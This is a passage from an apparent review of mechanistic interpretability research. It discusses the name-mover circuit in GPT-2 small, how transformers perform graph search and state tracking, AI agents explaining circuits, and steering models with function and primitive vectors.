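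The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

- At the second "Tom", duplicate token heads attend to the first "Tom" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by a longer route. They attend to the word after the first "Tom", which previous token heads have marked as coming after that name.
- At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "Tom" and pick up this information. They add it to the queries of the name mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to "Tom".
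- The name mover heads attend mainly to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues also checked that the name movers copy names in general. They calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Their most informative experiments tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "Tom" or the position where "Tom" first appeared. The heads pass on both, but the position has more effect. The researchers replaced the activations of the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from other sentences. When those sentences had a different position signal, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences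 had different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much.

GPT-2 small therefore doesn't quite follow the three-step algorithm. No class of heads lists all the names, and the model mostly rules out a position rather than a name. More accurately, the model records where the repeated name first appeared, avoids attending to that position, and copies the name it attends to instead. This is a claim about representation, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. It came from exploring the network, and nothing in the original three steps suggested it.

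### Which parts of the account are algorithmic

The study mixes claims about what the heads do with claims about where the work happens:

| Finding | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Three late heads do most to raise the right name's score directly | A location |
| These heads copy whichever name they attend to | An operation |
| Four earlier heads change where the name movers attend | Locations and a connection between steps |
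| Those four heads pass on a position and, less importantly, a name | A representation |
| Two heads lower the score of the name they attend to | An operation with no confirmed purpose |
| Eight backup heads can take over if researchers disable the name movers | Locations, with no account of what triggers the switch |
| The model fails if researchers disable every feedforward layer after the first | A location |

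The findings about operations, representations and connections give an algorithmic explanation of part of the task. The finding about feedforward layers gives none, because it doesn't show what those layers compute.

The two heads that lower the score seem out of place in a procedure for choosing the right name. Wang and colleagues guess that they help the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. This explanation belongs to Marr's computational level, since it depends on what training rewards.

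The name circuit is also useful for comparing AlgEval with the position of Vilas and colleagues (2024), who drew on cognitive neuroscience and wanted work at all three of Marr's levels. The levels are hard to separate in this circuit. Researchers had to locate the S-inhibition heads before they could test what those heads pass on, and they had to consider the training objective to suggest a use for the heads that push against the correct name. For this circuit, at least, studying all three levels seems sounder than putting one first.

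### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues measured performance by how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. *F*(*M*) is the average difference in the whole model, and *F*(*C*) is the average when only the circuit is working normally. To find *F*(*C*), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. *F*(*M*) was 3.56, which means odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. *F*(*C*) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the difference, which gives odds of about 22 to 1.

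This score can't show that the circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower scores, came within 0.1 of the whole model. The researchers therefore also removed the same set of heads, *K*, from the circuit and from the model, and checked whether they still behaved alike:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small.

Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the model left only a small gap between their scores. Removing sets chosen to make the gap as large as possible raised it to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently to losing the same heads.

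The measure also compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this task as a test case, and reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of the answers right. The gap from 99.3% is probably due to the scoring, since a model can give "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom" but give "the" a higher probability than either. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. They designed their averaging method to leave that kind of constant information in place.

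Their explanation did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors, as in "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna sat down. Tom handed the keys to". On sentences like this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "Tom" instead of "Anna", the error rate was only 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause. A list of the 26 heads, with no account of what they do, would not have led to this prediction. But Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found the weakness without studying the circuit.

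The result also counts against the three-step algorithm. If the model removed every repeated name, it would have no name left to output, yet it still ranked the right name higher about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Anna", which their account doesn't cover. They had explained a procedure for one type of sentence, but the model does something more complicated on others.

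The contrast between procedures and circuits is therefore more useful for sorting the claims within a study than for dividing two fields.

### Whether to explain the whole model

All this work explained how a small model chooses between two names. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a few heads with large direct effects on the output. But some of these heads didn't attend to either name, which suggests a more complex procedure.

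Some critics think that fully reverse-engineering large models is the wrong goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called the quest misguided in an AI Frontiers commentary, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a more pragmatic approach in December 2025. The practical case for this view is strong. A developer who needs to know whether a model is misleading its users only needs a method that answers that question reliably, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. A complete explanation might also arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

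The case for the ambitious goal is older. Amodei credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to "open the black box and understand all its pieces". Olah's 2023 essay gives a safety reason for wanting to understand every piece. People would like to know that a model will never manipulate them, even in situations nobody has tested, and average performance on a test can't establish that. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features (the properties it represents internally), they might be able to check them all.

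Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and says it has a significant chance of failing. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap. Another is the number of features. Olah hopes they will fall into families that researchers can understand together. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, so one description, with blanks for the token and the language, could cover many neurons. If different models learn the same features, researchers could also apply what they learn from one model to others.

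*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a reason to distrust partial explanations of large models. Bushnaq suggests that if someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get most of the common predictions roughly right. The same change in outputs could therefore reflect far more missing structure in a large model than in a small one. If so, an 87% score like the one for the name circuit would be less reassuring in a larger model. This is a good argument for caring about completeness, though it remains hard to achieve.

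Which side is right depends partly on what a developer needs to know. Partial methods can be enough to find or fix a specific fault, and researchers can judge them by whether they succeed. A guarantee about every situation would need something much closer to the full explanation Olah wants. AlgEval falls between these positions. Its goal is to identify the procedure behind a task, which may not require an account of every component, but also to develop a general vocabulary of primitives that applies across tasks and models.

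### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might do much of this work. In 2025 Eberle and colleagues said that AI-assisted interpretability "cannot replace hypothesis-driven research", because models probably didn't yet have the reasoning skills to design rigorous tests of algorithms.

Olah worried instead that people who use AI to check the safety of AI would have to trust the system doing the checking. He also admitted to an aesthetic dislike of results that no person can follow, such as the computer proof of the four colour theorem. But he thought there was a significant chance that automation would be very important, and he liked the idea of AI speeding up the research while people verified the important parts.

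In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on six circuits that people had already explained, including the name circuit. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. For each task, it received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and had to work out what each component did. In each round, it studied the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments, which could include activation patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

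The agent designed some sensible tests. For the name task, it wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether a head worked only with people. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published human explanations. The agent's were competitive but didn't always match.

Mistakes or gaps in the human work caused some of the disagreements. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

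These results weaken the claim that models lack the reasoning skills to form and test hypotheses. But Haklay and colleagues also gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked it to explain each component in one go. It did about as well as the agent. The agent may have gained little from designing its own experiments, or the scoring may have missed the benefit because it counted only the final explanations.

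Another complication is that the agent may remember published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it recited the published account, including the layer and number of individual heads. To test how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once the noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Accuracy changed little with less noise, perhaps because the agent remembered the answer or because enough of the real signal remained.

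Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't use human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score each grouping of heads from −1 to 1. On the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent averaged 0.03, the one-go version averaged −0.08, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The agent's groupings captured some real structure, but usually less than the experts' did. Even a perfect score would show only that similar heads were grouped together, and the agent could still have described their job wrongly.

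People also chose the tasks, found the circuits and supplied the tools in advance. The agent explained one component at a time, whereas Eberle and colleagues are interested in hypotheses about whole procedures. Models might be able to produce these too, since Claude guessed a high-level algorithm close to the published one for a task about which object is in which box. But with so few well-studied tasks, a good guess is weak evidence of scientific reasoning.

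The study shows that a 2025 model could form and test useful hypotheses about the parts of a known circuit, and later models may do better. Haklay and colleagues didn't test whether an AI system can discover the whole procedure behind a task that nobody has explained.

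## Testing candidate algorithms: graph search and state tracking

Graph search and state tracking are good tasks for testing candidate algorithms because computer scientists know several algorithms for each task and can list the intermediate results each algorithm produces. Eberle and colleagues chose graph search for their room study.

### Two ways to search a hotel

A graph is a set of points, called nodes or vertices, joined by edges. In the room study, the nodes are rooms in a hotel and the edges are connections between them. The lobby connects to rooms O and G. Room O connects to W and Q, and room G connects to V and M. Only one route leads from the lobby to each room, so this graph is a tree.

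Breadth-first search visits every room one connection away from the lobby before it visits any room two connections away. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it goes back to try another. If both searches take rooms in the order given above and cover the whole hotel, they visit them like this:

| Search | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
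| Breadth-first | Lobby | O | G | W | Q | V | M |
| Depth-first | Lobby | O | W | Q | G | V | M |

Both searches keep a list of rooms they have discovered but not yet visited. Breadth-first search next visits the room that has been on the list longest, and depth-first search visits one of the most recently added rooms.

Either search could also start with G instead of O, or visit Q before W, so each has eight possible orders on this tree. But no order fits both searches, because breadth-first search always visits both O and G before any of the last four rooms, while depth-first search finishes one branch before entering the other.

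### Looking for search steps in Llama

Eberle and colleagues described the hotel in a prompt and asked whether someone could get from the lobby to W, telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The answer was a single token, so any search had to happen within one pass through the network.

They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of the search by visiting one room or one pair of connected rooms, although they allowed that a layer might evaluate several connections at once. If each layer did carry out one step, researchers could find the order of the search by examining the layers in sequence.

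They first compared how much the final token in the 8B model attended to rooms on the correct and incorrect paths. The correct path got more attention (*b* = 0.33, standard error 0.07, *p* = 0.000007). The 0.33 is a difference in log odds, so if rooms on the incorrect path received 1% of the attention, those on the correct path would receive about 1.4%. The correct path got significantly more attention in 14 of the 32 layers and significantly less in 3. Attention to the goal, W, peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention to the correct response rose around layer 19.

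Eberle and colleagues think the model gradually directs its attention along the path to the goal, instead of searching every room.

Next they tried to extract a sequence of steps from the model's internal vectors. At each layer *i*, they measured the similarity of every pair of room tokens *x* and *y* by multiplying their vectors together:

*V*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *u*ᵢ,ₓ · *u*ᵢ,ᵧ

They treated the most similar pair at each layer as the model's step there, then compared this sequence of pairs with the connections that breadth-first and depth-first search would follow, in every possible order. One measure was the length of the longest series of steps in the right order, even if other layers came between them.

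For example, the depth-first search in the table follows the connections lobby–O, O–W, O–Q, lobby–G, G–V and G–M. Suppose the layers gave lobby–O, W–Q, O–W and lobby–G. Three of these are in the same order as in the search, and W–Q isn't a connection, so the match would be three steps out of six, or 0.5. Breadth-first search follows lobby–G before O–W, so at most two steps would match, giving 0.33.

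The actual matches were much worse, averaging 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search. The pattern of similarities among the rooms also changed smoothly, with neighbouring layers scoring above 0.95 from layer 4 onwards, so there was no sign of separate steps. The 70B model gave similar results. It separated the correct and incorrect paths more clearly, but its layers didn't match either search closely.

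### What the mismatch rules out

These results count against the hypothesis that Llama runs a complete breadth-first or depth-first search at one step per layer, with each step showing up as the most similar pair of room tokens. Llama might still be searching, but taking several steps in one layer or spreading one step over several layers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a theoretical network that uses a whole block of layers for each part of a calculation. Llama might also track its current room in the vector at the final token, which a comparison of room tokens would miss.

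The match scores are also hard to interpret because neither the main paper nor its appendix gives a chance baseline. Seven rooms make 21 pairs. If we picked a pair at random for each of 32 layers, we would complete about 1.5 of the six steps of a given search, in order from the first, for a score of 0.25. The score would be higher if we could also skip steps in the search. The comparison is rough because neighbouring layers are so similar that their pairs aren't independent. But it suggests that 0.18 and 0.24 may be no better than chance, and that the slightly higher score for depth-first search means very little.

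The prompts didn't require a search either. The appendix lists four yes-or-no prompts about the same hotel, with W, Q, V and M as the goals. Every goal is reachable, so a model could answer all four correctly by always saying "Yes", or by only checking whether the room's letter appeared in the description.

The attention result has a similar weakness. The question names the goal, which is on the correct path, so attention heads that detect repeated tokens, like those in GPT-2 small's name circuit, might favour that path without any search. Slides from Stanford's course also point out that attention from the goal token seems to peak at the room next to it on the same branch, and suggest that the model might be locally checking the goal and its neighbour.

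We can't tell from the very small *p*-value whether the pattern would appear with a different hotel. The degrees of freedom (2,015 overall and 31 for each layer) fit a data set with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and two paths. If Eberle and colleagues calculated the *p*-value this way, the result shows only that the pattern is consistent across one network's heads.

All this evidence is correlational, because the study never changed the model's activity to see whether its answer changed. AlgEval's own method ends with ablations, but this study did not include them. Eberle and colleagues write that the attention patterns suggest current models don't build a full world model or search exhaustively. One small tree and four questions with the same answer are not enough evidence for that conclusion.

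### A network that climbs from the goal

Researchers can test these ideas more thoroughly on small networks that they train to search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million weights to find the path from the root (the top node) of a 16-node tree to a goal node. Each prompt listed the tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

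This task does require a search. The network has to choose the correct branch as soon as it starts writing, without writing out intermediate steps first.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backwards from the goal. This is an efficient way to find a path through a tree, because a node can have two children but only one parent, so the network never has to choose between branches on the way up. In the hotel, it would go from W to O and from O to the lobby without checking G. Eberle and colleagues tested only searches that start from the lobby, so they could have missed a simple algorithm like this one.

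The first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position and the goal to the final position. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the parent of the last node reached and copies that parent to the final position. The network can therefore climb five edges in six layers.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this using causal scrubbing, a method that replaces an activation with one that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. They predicted, for example, that the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal. If so, they could swap its output between two trees that had the same node in that position, however different the trees were otherwise, and the network should work as well as before. They measured how much of its performance survived:

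share recovered = (*L*scrubbed − *L*random) / (*L*model − *L*random)

*L* is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions, and the random value comes from giving every token the same score. For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100%. This is much better evidence than a sequence of steps that looks similar, because the swaps would have made the predictions worse if the heads had been using other information about the tree.

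When the goal is further away, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions with no other use, such as commas, then joins them at the final position. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by replacing the stored paths after layer 4 with paths from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

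The network's last two layers also apply a heuristic, raising the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This often helps because a child without children can't lead to a distant goal.

One step per layer is therefore a good description of how this network handles short paths, but not of everything it does. The network also had two advantages in this study that a language model reading ordinary text lacks. Each node had separate tokens as a parent and as a child, which makes the lookup easier, and the prompts analysed all listed the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards.

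A network may need fewer layers if it can write out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on the same kind of problem. The transformers write out the path from the goal to the root, then reverse it.

### Searching from every node at once

Climbing from the goal is harder when nodes can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used such graphs, with one-way edges and no loops. They gave small transformers a start and a goal and asked for the next node on a path between them.

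Saparov and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the training examples. Simple random graphs rarely require searching more than one or two steps ahead, and models trained on them did badly when they had to search further. They therefore built a balanced training set that covered a wide range of distances and gave no advantage to shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on this set was nearly perfect on all the test sets.

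In one proposed algorithm, the model searches from every node at the same time. Each node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the model finds a node at the edge of each set and adds the nodes reachable from it.

Suppose the graph is a chain from A to I, and each node starts with a set that reaches one edge ahead. A can reach B, and B can reach C, so merging their sets extends A's range to C. The other nodes extend their ranges at the same time, so C can now reach E, and A's next merge extends its range to E. A third merge extends it to I, eight edges from A. Brinkmann's network would climb only three edges in the same number of layers.

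This model searches systematically, but no single order of node visits describes its search. Researchers who looked for one visited node per layer would find no good match and might conclude that the model wasn't searching.

Saparov and colleagues tested their hypothesis with a method that doesn't require researchers to specify the algorithm in advance. They changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important attention step relied on, and used this to reconstruct how information moved through the network. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the path to the final token.

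They did this for 2,000 examples. The merging algorithm explained almost all of the trained models' answers, but the method didn't find it in a network with random weights. This control matters because a flexible enough method might find merges anywhere. However, the method discarded some attention steps that didn't fit the hypothesis, and Saparov and colleagues accept that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

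The trained models carried out the algorithm less efficiently than they could have, often merging smaller sets than the largest available. A model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could manage 13 or 14, but no more. Saparov and colleagues think this is because the model had more layers than it needed, so it could succeed in training without doubling its range every time.

In networks with a fixed number of layers and width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Neither making the networks bigger nor letting them write out search steps clearly helped. So even when researchers can identify a good algorithm in a small model, larger models won't necessarily learn to use it on harder problems.

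Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, partly explain why training data matter so much. They studied a simplified transformer whose task is to determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected. They proved that *L* layers are enough for any graph whose diameter is at most 3^*L*, where the diameter is the greatest number of edges on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. Six layers are therefore enough for diameters up to 729.

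Ye and colleagues also proved that the model learns the general algorithm if most of its training graphs fall within this limit, and otherwise learns a simple heuristic based on how many edges each node has. In experiments, keeping the training graphs within the limit led standard transformers to learn the algorithm too. A researcher testing a search hypothesis therefore needs to know how large the training graphs were, since the same design can produce either result.

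A model can also divide a search between its layers and its written output. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses a depth-first search in which the model writes down each visit. Within a single pass, attention heads find which neighbours the model hasn't visited and which can reach the goal within a certain distance. Such a model's text would show a depth-first search, while its layers would do something closer to the merging that Saparov and colleagues found.

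### Predictions about shuffled objects

State tracking means working out the state of something after a series of changes, such as where the chess pieces are after 20 moves. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a simple version in which a model reads a series of shuffles and has to give the order of the objects after each one. If the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

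They used three objects in some experiments and five in others. The five-object version is useful because many other state-tracking problems can be converted into it. For each version, they generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles and used 90% of them to train language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

Before looking inside the models, they set out four possible algorithms:

- A *sequential* algorithm applies one shuffle after another, using a new layer each time. It would need about 100 layers for 100 shuffles.
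- A *parallel* algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects, but probably not for five.
- An *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of two shuffles, then four, then eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.
- A *parity-associative* algorithm first works out whether the whole sequence is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining neighbouring shuffles.

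The associative algorithm works because the grouping of shuffles doesn't affect the result. For four shuffles,

*a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃)

Knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even (the parity) rules out half of the possible answers. Three objects have six possible orders, and three of these need an even number of swaps. A model can find the parity by counting the shuffles that take an odd number of swaps, without tracking where any object is.

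Li and colleagues then predicted what probes and activation patching would find for each algorithm. For the patching tests, they used two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, and patched every position up to a chosen point in one layer. If the answer changed, those positions still held information about the first shuffle that affected the answer. Otherwise, the information had already moved to later positions.

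Two of the algorithms make these predictions:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the order of the objects | Works for sequences about twice as long with each layer | The same |
| Probe for parity | Doesn't succeed before the probe for order | Succeeds in an early layer |
| Patching | The replaced stretch must roughly double in length with each layer to change the answer | In the middle layers, the answer changes but its parity can still be wrong |

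If the model uses the sequential algorithm, a probe for the order should be able to cover one more shuffle at each layer. If it uses the parallel algorithm, the probe should succeed on shuffle sequences of every length after a fixed number of layers.

This is a better test than the comparison in the room study because each algorithm makes several predictions that differ from those of the others. The hypotheses also include different relationships between layers and steps, so the researchers don't have to assume that one layer is one step, and the probes can show if that is false.

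### Which models learned which mechanism

Some models matched the associative predictions, and the rest matched the parity-associative ones. Probing and patching always put a given model in the same group. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel algorithms.

In parity-associative models with three objects, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This closely matches what we would expect if the model had computed only the parity, since three orders would still be possible.

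These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles. Li and colleagues measured the share of sequence lengths for which a head attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones. The best head in the three-object parity-associative model they examined scored 90.1%, compared with 3.3% for the best head in the associative model.

The mechanism also affected the models' mistakes. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain sequence length, then quickly got worse. Parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences too long for them to get the order right, whereas associative models began to get parity and order wrong at the same length. Associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

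GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Model size made little difference. Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed which mechanism a model learned.

Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned. First training a model to predict parity led it to learn the parity-associative mechanism, even for Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training on artificial documents whose "words" were shuffles, grouped by topic, led to the associative mechanism. Training on random documents, as a control, had no effect.

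These counts are less certain than the detailed results, because Li and colleagues classified the models by how their errors changed with length early in training, instead of running every test on each one. They also stress that a model following the associative algorithm must pass these tests, but a model that passes might be doing something more complicated. For instance, Li and colleagues don't fully explain how parity-associative models combine the remaining information, and say that the models' method for doing so is brittle and may rely on memorised cases.

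### Tracking objects in ordinary sentences

All these networks were trained specifically on the task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models without such training, including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The models were given a short description of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then had to say what was in one of the boxes.

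Tang and colleagues first asked whether the model keeps a running record of all the boxes as it reads. If it does, a probe at the final token should find the location of every object mentioned in the text. In CodeLlama, these probes were right less than 30% of the time (guessing would give about 12%). Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time (guessing would give 50%). So the model seems to gather information about a box only when it has to answer a question about it.

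The model seems to collect the relevant objects from different parts of the text in parallel. If it applied the changes to that box one at a time, in successive layers, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues didn't find this pattern.

They suggest that this differs from the shuffling results because the instructions name each object. To find out what is in Box 1, a model can look for objects that the text connects with Box 1. In the shuffling task, "swap the first two" doesn't identify the objects, so which ones move depends on everything that came before. A model's procedure on one state-tracking task may therefore be a poor guide to its procedure on another.

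The shortcut can cause errors. When an instruction removes an object, the models attach a kind of tag that makes them less likely to name that object anywhere. If the text removed a jar from one box and put a jar in another, the tag could suppress the correct answer. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict new kinds of mistake, and found them when they tested the models. Cancelling the tag fixed some of the errors. This is the sort of practical benefit AlgEval is meant to provide, although the explanation covers only one operation, not a complete algorithm.

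### How far a fixed number of layers can go

The associative algorithm needs one more layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so a model with a fixed number of layers can use it only up to a certain length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises a more general theoretical result for five objects. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can track the objects through arbitrarily long sequences in a single pass. Such a transformer could do so if it wrote out enough intermediate steps.

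Other designs can do better. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) compares a 12-layer GPT-2 with a transformer whose design includes a combining procedure similar to the associative algorithm. The second model made very few errors, even on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents shuffles as computer code that sometimes prints the current values. Transformers still failed, but some recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read, did well.

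Written reasoning helps some, but not all, current language models with long sequences. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which items swapped rooms. With written reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, and five solved at most one.

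## Recurring operations in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can compare the text with the model's internal activity at each word. Lippl, McGee and colleagues did this in *AlgoTrace* (ICML 2026), which puts into practice part of AlgEval, a programme three of them had proposed. They looked for operations that recur as a model works through a problem, rather than starting with complete candidate algorithms. They then tried to switch those operations on.

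They mainly studied Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that Microsoft trained further to reason at length. The models solved travelling-salesperson problems, logic puzzles, competition mathematics problems and route-finding problems on trees.

### A route through six cities

A travelling salesperson has to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. One of the study's prompts gives these distances between six cities:

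| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | City 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 0 | 44 | 45 | 45 | 42 | 37 |
| City 1 | | 36 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| City 2 | | | 32 | 38 | 42 |
| City 3 | | | | 46 | 31 |
| City 4 | | | | | 26 |

A brute-force search checks every route, and there are 60 here if a route and its reverse count as one. The nearest-neighbour heuristic always goes to the closest unvisited city. Starting from city 0, it goes to 5, 4, 1, 3 and 2, then returns to 0, for a total distance of 195.

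This is the shortest route, so both methods give the same answer. When the heuristic starts from city 1, however, it produces a longer route, of length 211. A model that answers 195 could have used either method, but its written reasoning might show which.

### Sorting the steps into clusters

Lippl and colleagues ran the models' responses through Phi-4 and recorded the residual stream at layer 17 of 40 for every token. They then grouped these vectors using *k*-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to the average of its cluster. They used 50 clusters, but 30 or 100 gave similar results.

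Next they read the text around each cluster's tokens to guess what the cluster was for. One cluster was active where the model picked the closest city, so they named it "nearest neighbor". A second usually came just before a new route, and a third just before the model added up distances. They also automated the labeling by giving GPT-4o 50 tokens from each cluster, with 15 tokens of context on either side, and asking for a short label.

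Lippl and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with their own, but some of the matches are loose. GPT-4o labelled the nearest-neighbour cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which would also fit several other methods. Of the 46 clusters they labelled this way, eight seemed to track punctuation, city names or other features of the text rather than operations.

The tokens in a cluster can also be a poor guide to its role. One cluster was mostly active on the total distance of a finished route. A comparison or check often came next, so Lippl and colleagues guessed that the cluster helped start the checking.

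They then counted how often each cluster followed each of the others, and grouped those that often occurred in sequence. Most transitions were between clusters in the same group. On the travelling-salesperson problems, some groups corresponded to recognisable stages, such as writing a route or adding up its distances.

An algorithmic explanation needs this kind of information about order. But some of the regularity must come from how people write routes, with arrows between cities. Pylyshyn's Morse code box is a useful warning here too.

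### Vectors that set off a task

Lippl and colleagues tested their guesses by adapting a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). If a prompt contains pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and then the single word "early", a language model can answer "late" without being told to give opposites. It must therefore represent the task somehow.

Todd and colleagues recorded the average output of each attention head on many prompts like this. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its earlier average. They measured how much this helped:

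effect of a head = *P*(correct answer with the replacement) − *P*(correct answer without it)

They averaged each head's effect over many tasks and picked the heads with the largest averages, which came to 10 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

Adding these vectors to GPT-J's residual stream let it do the tasks without seeing any examples. Its accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

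Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which identifies a function for the program to run. The vector doesn't perform the task itself. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. The antonym vector therefore helps to show how the model selects a task, but provides little evidence about how it finds the opposite of a word.

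Later results fit this interpretation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors in six models on 12 tasks and finds that they work best when the model can already do the task fairly well without examples. On one task, naming a word's category, accuracy with steering was 90.2% in a Gemma model and 8.5% in a Llama model.

### Injecting an operation

Lippl and colleagues used clusters in place of example prompts. They chose 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads, using the same six word tasks as Todd and colleagues to find the ones with the largest effects. For each cluster, they averaged each head's output over all the tokens in the cluster, then averaged the results for the 35 heads. This gave them a primitive vector, *v*, which they added to the residual stream:

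*h̃*ₗ(*x*, *t*) = *h*ₗ(*x*, *t*) + *αv*

Here *h*ₗ(*x*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t* when the model processes the text *x*, and *α* is the strength of the injection. If one number in the residual stream is 0.8, the matching number in the vector is 0.4, and *α* is 1.25, the new number is 1.3. A positive *α* should make the operation more common, and a negative *α* less common.

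Suppose Phi-4 is working on the six-city problem and has written "0 → 5 →". City 4 is the nearest unvisited city, 26 away, while city 1 is 29 away. If the nearest-neighbour vector works as its name suggests, adding it should make the model more likely to choose city 4, then city 1, then city 3. A vector that only made the token "4" more likely would stop helping as soon as another city was nearest.

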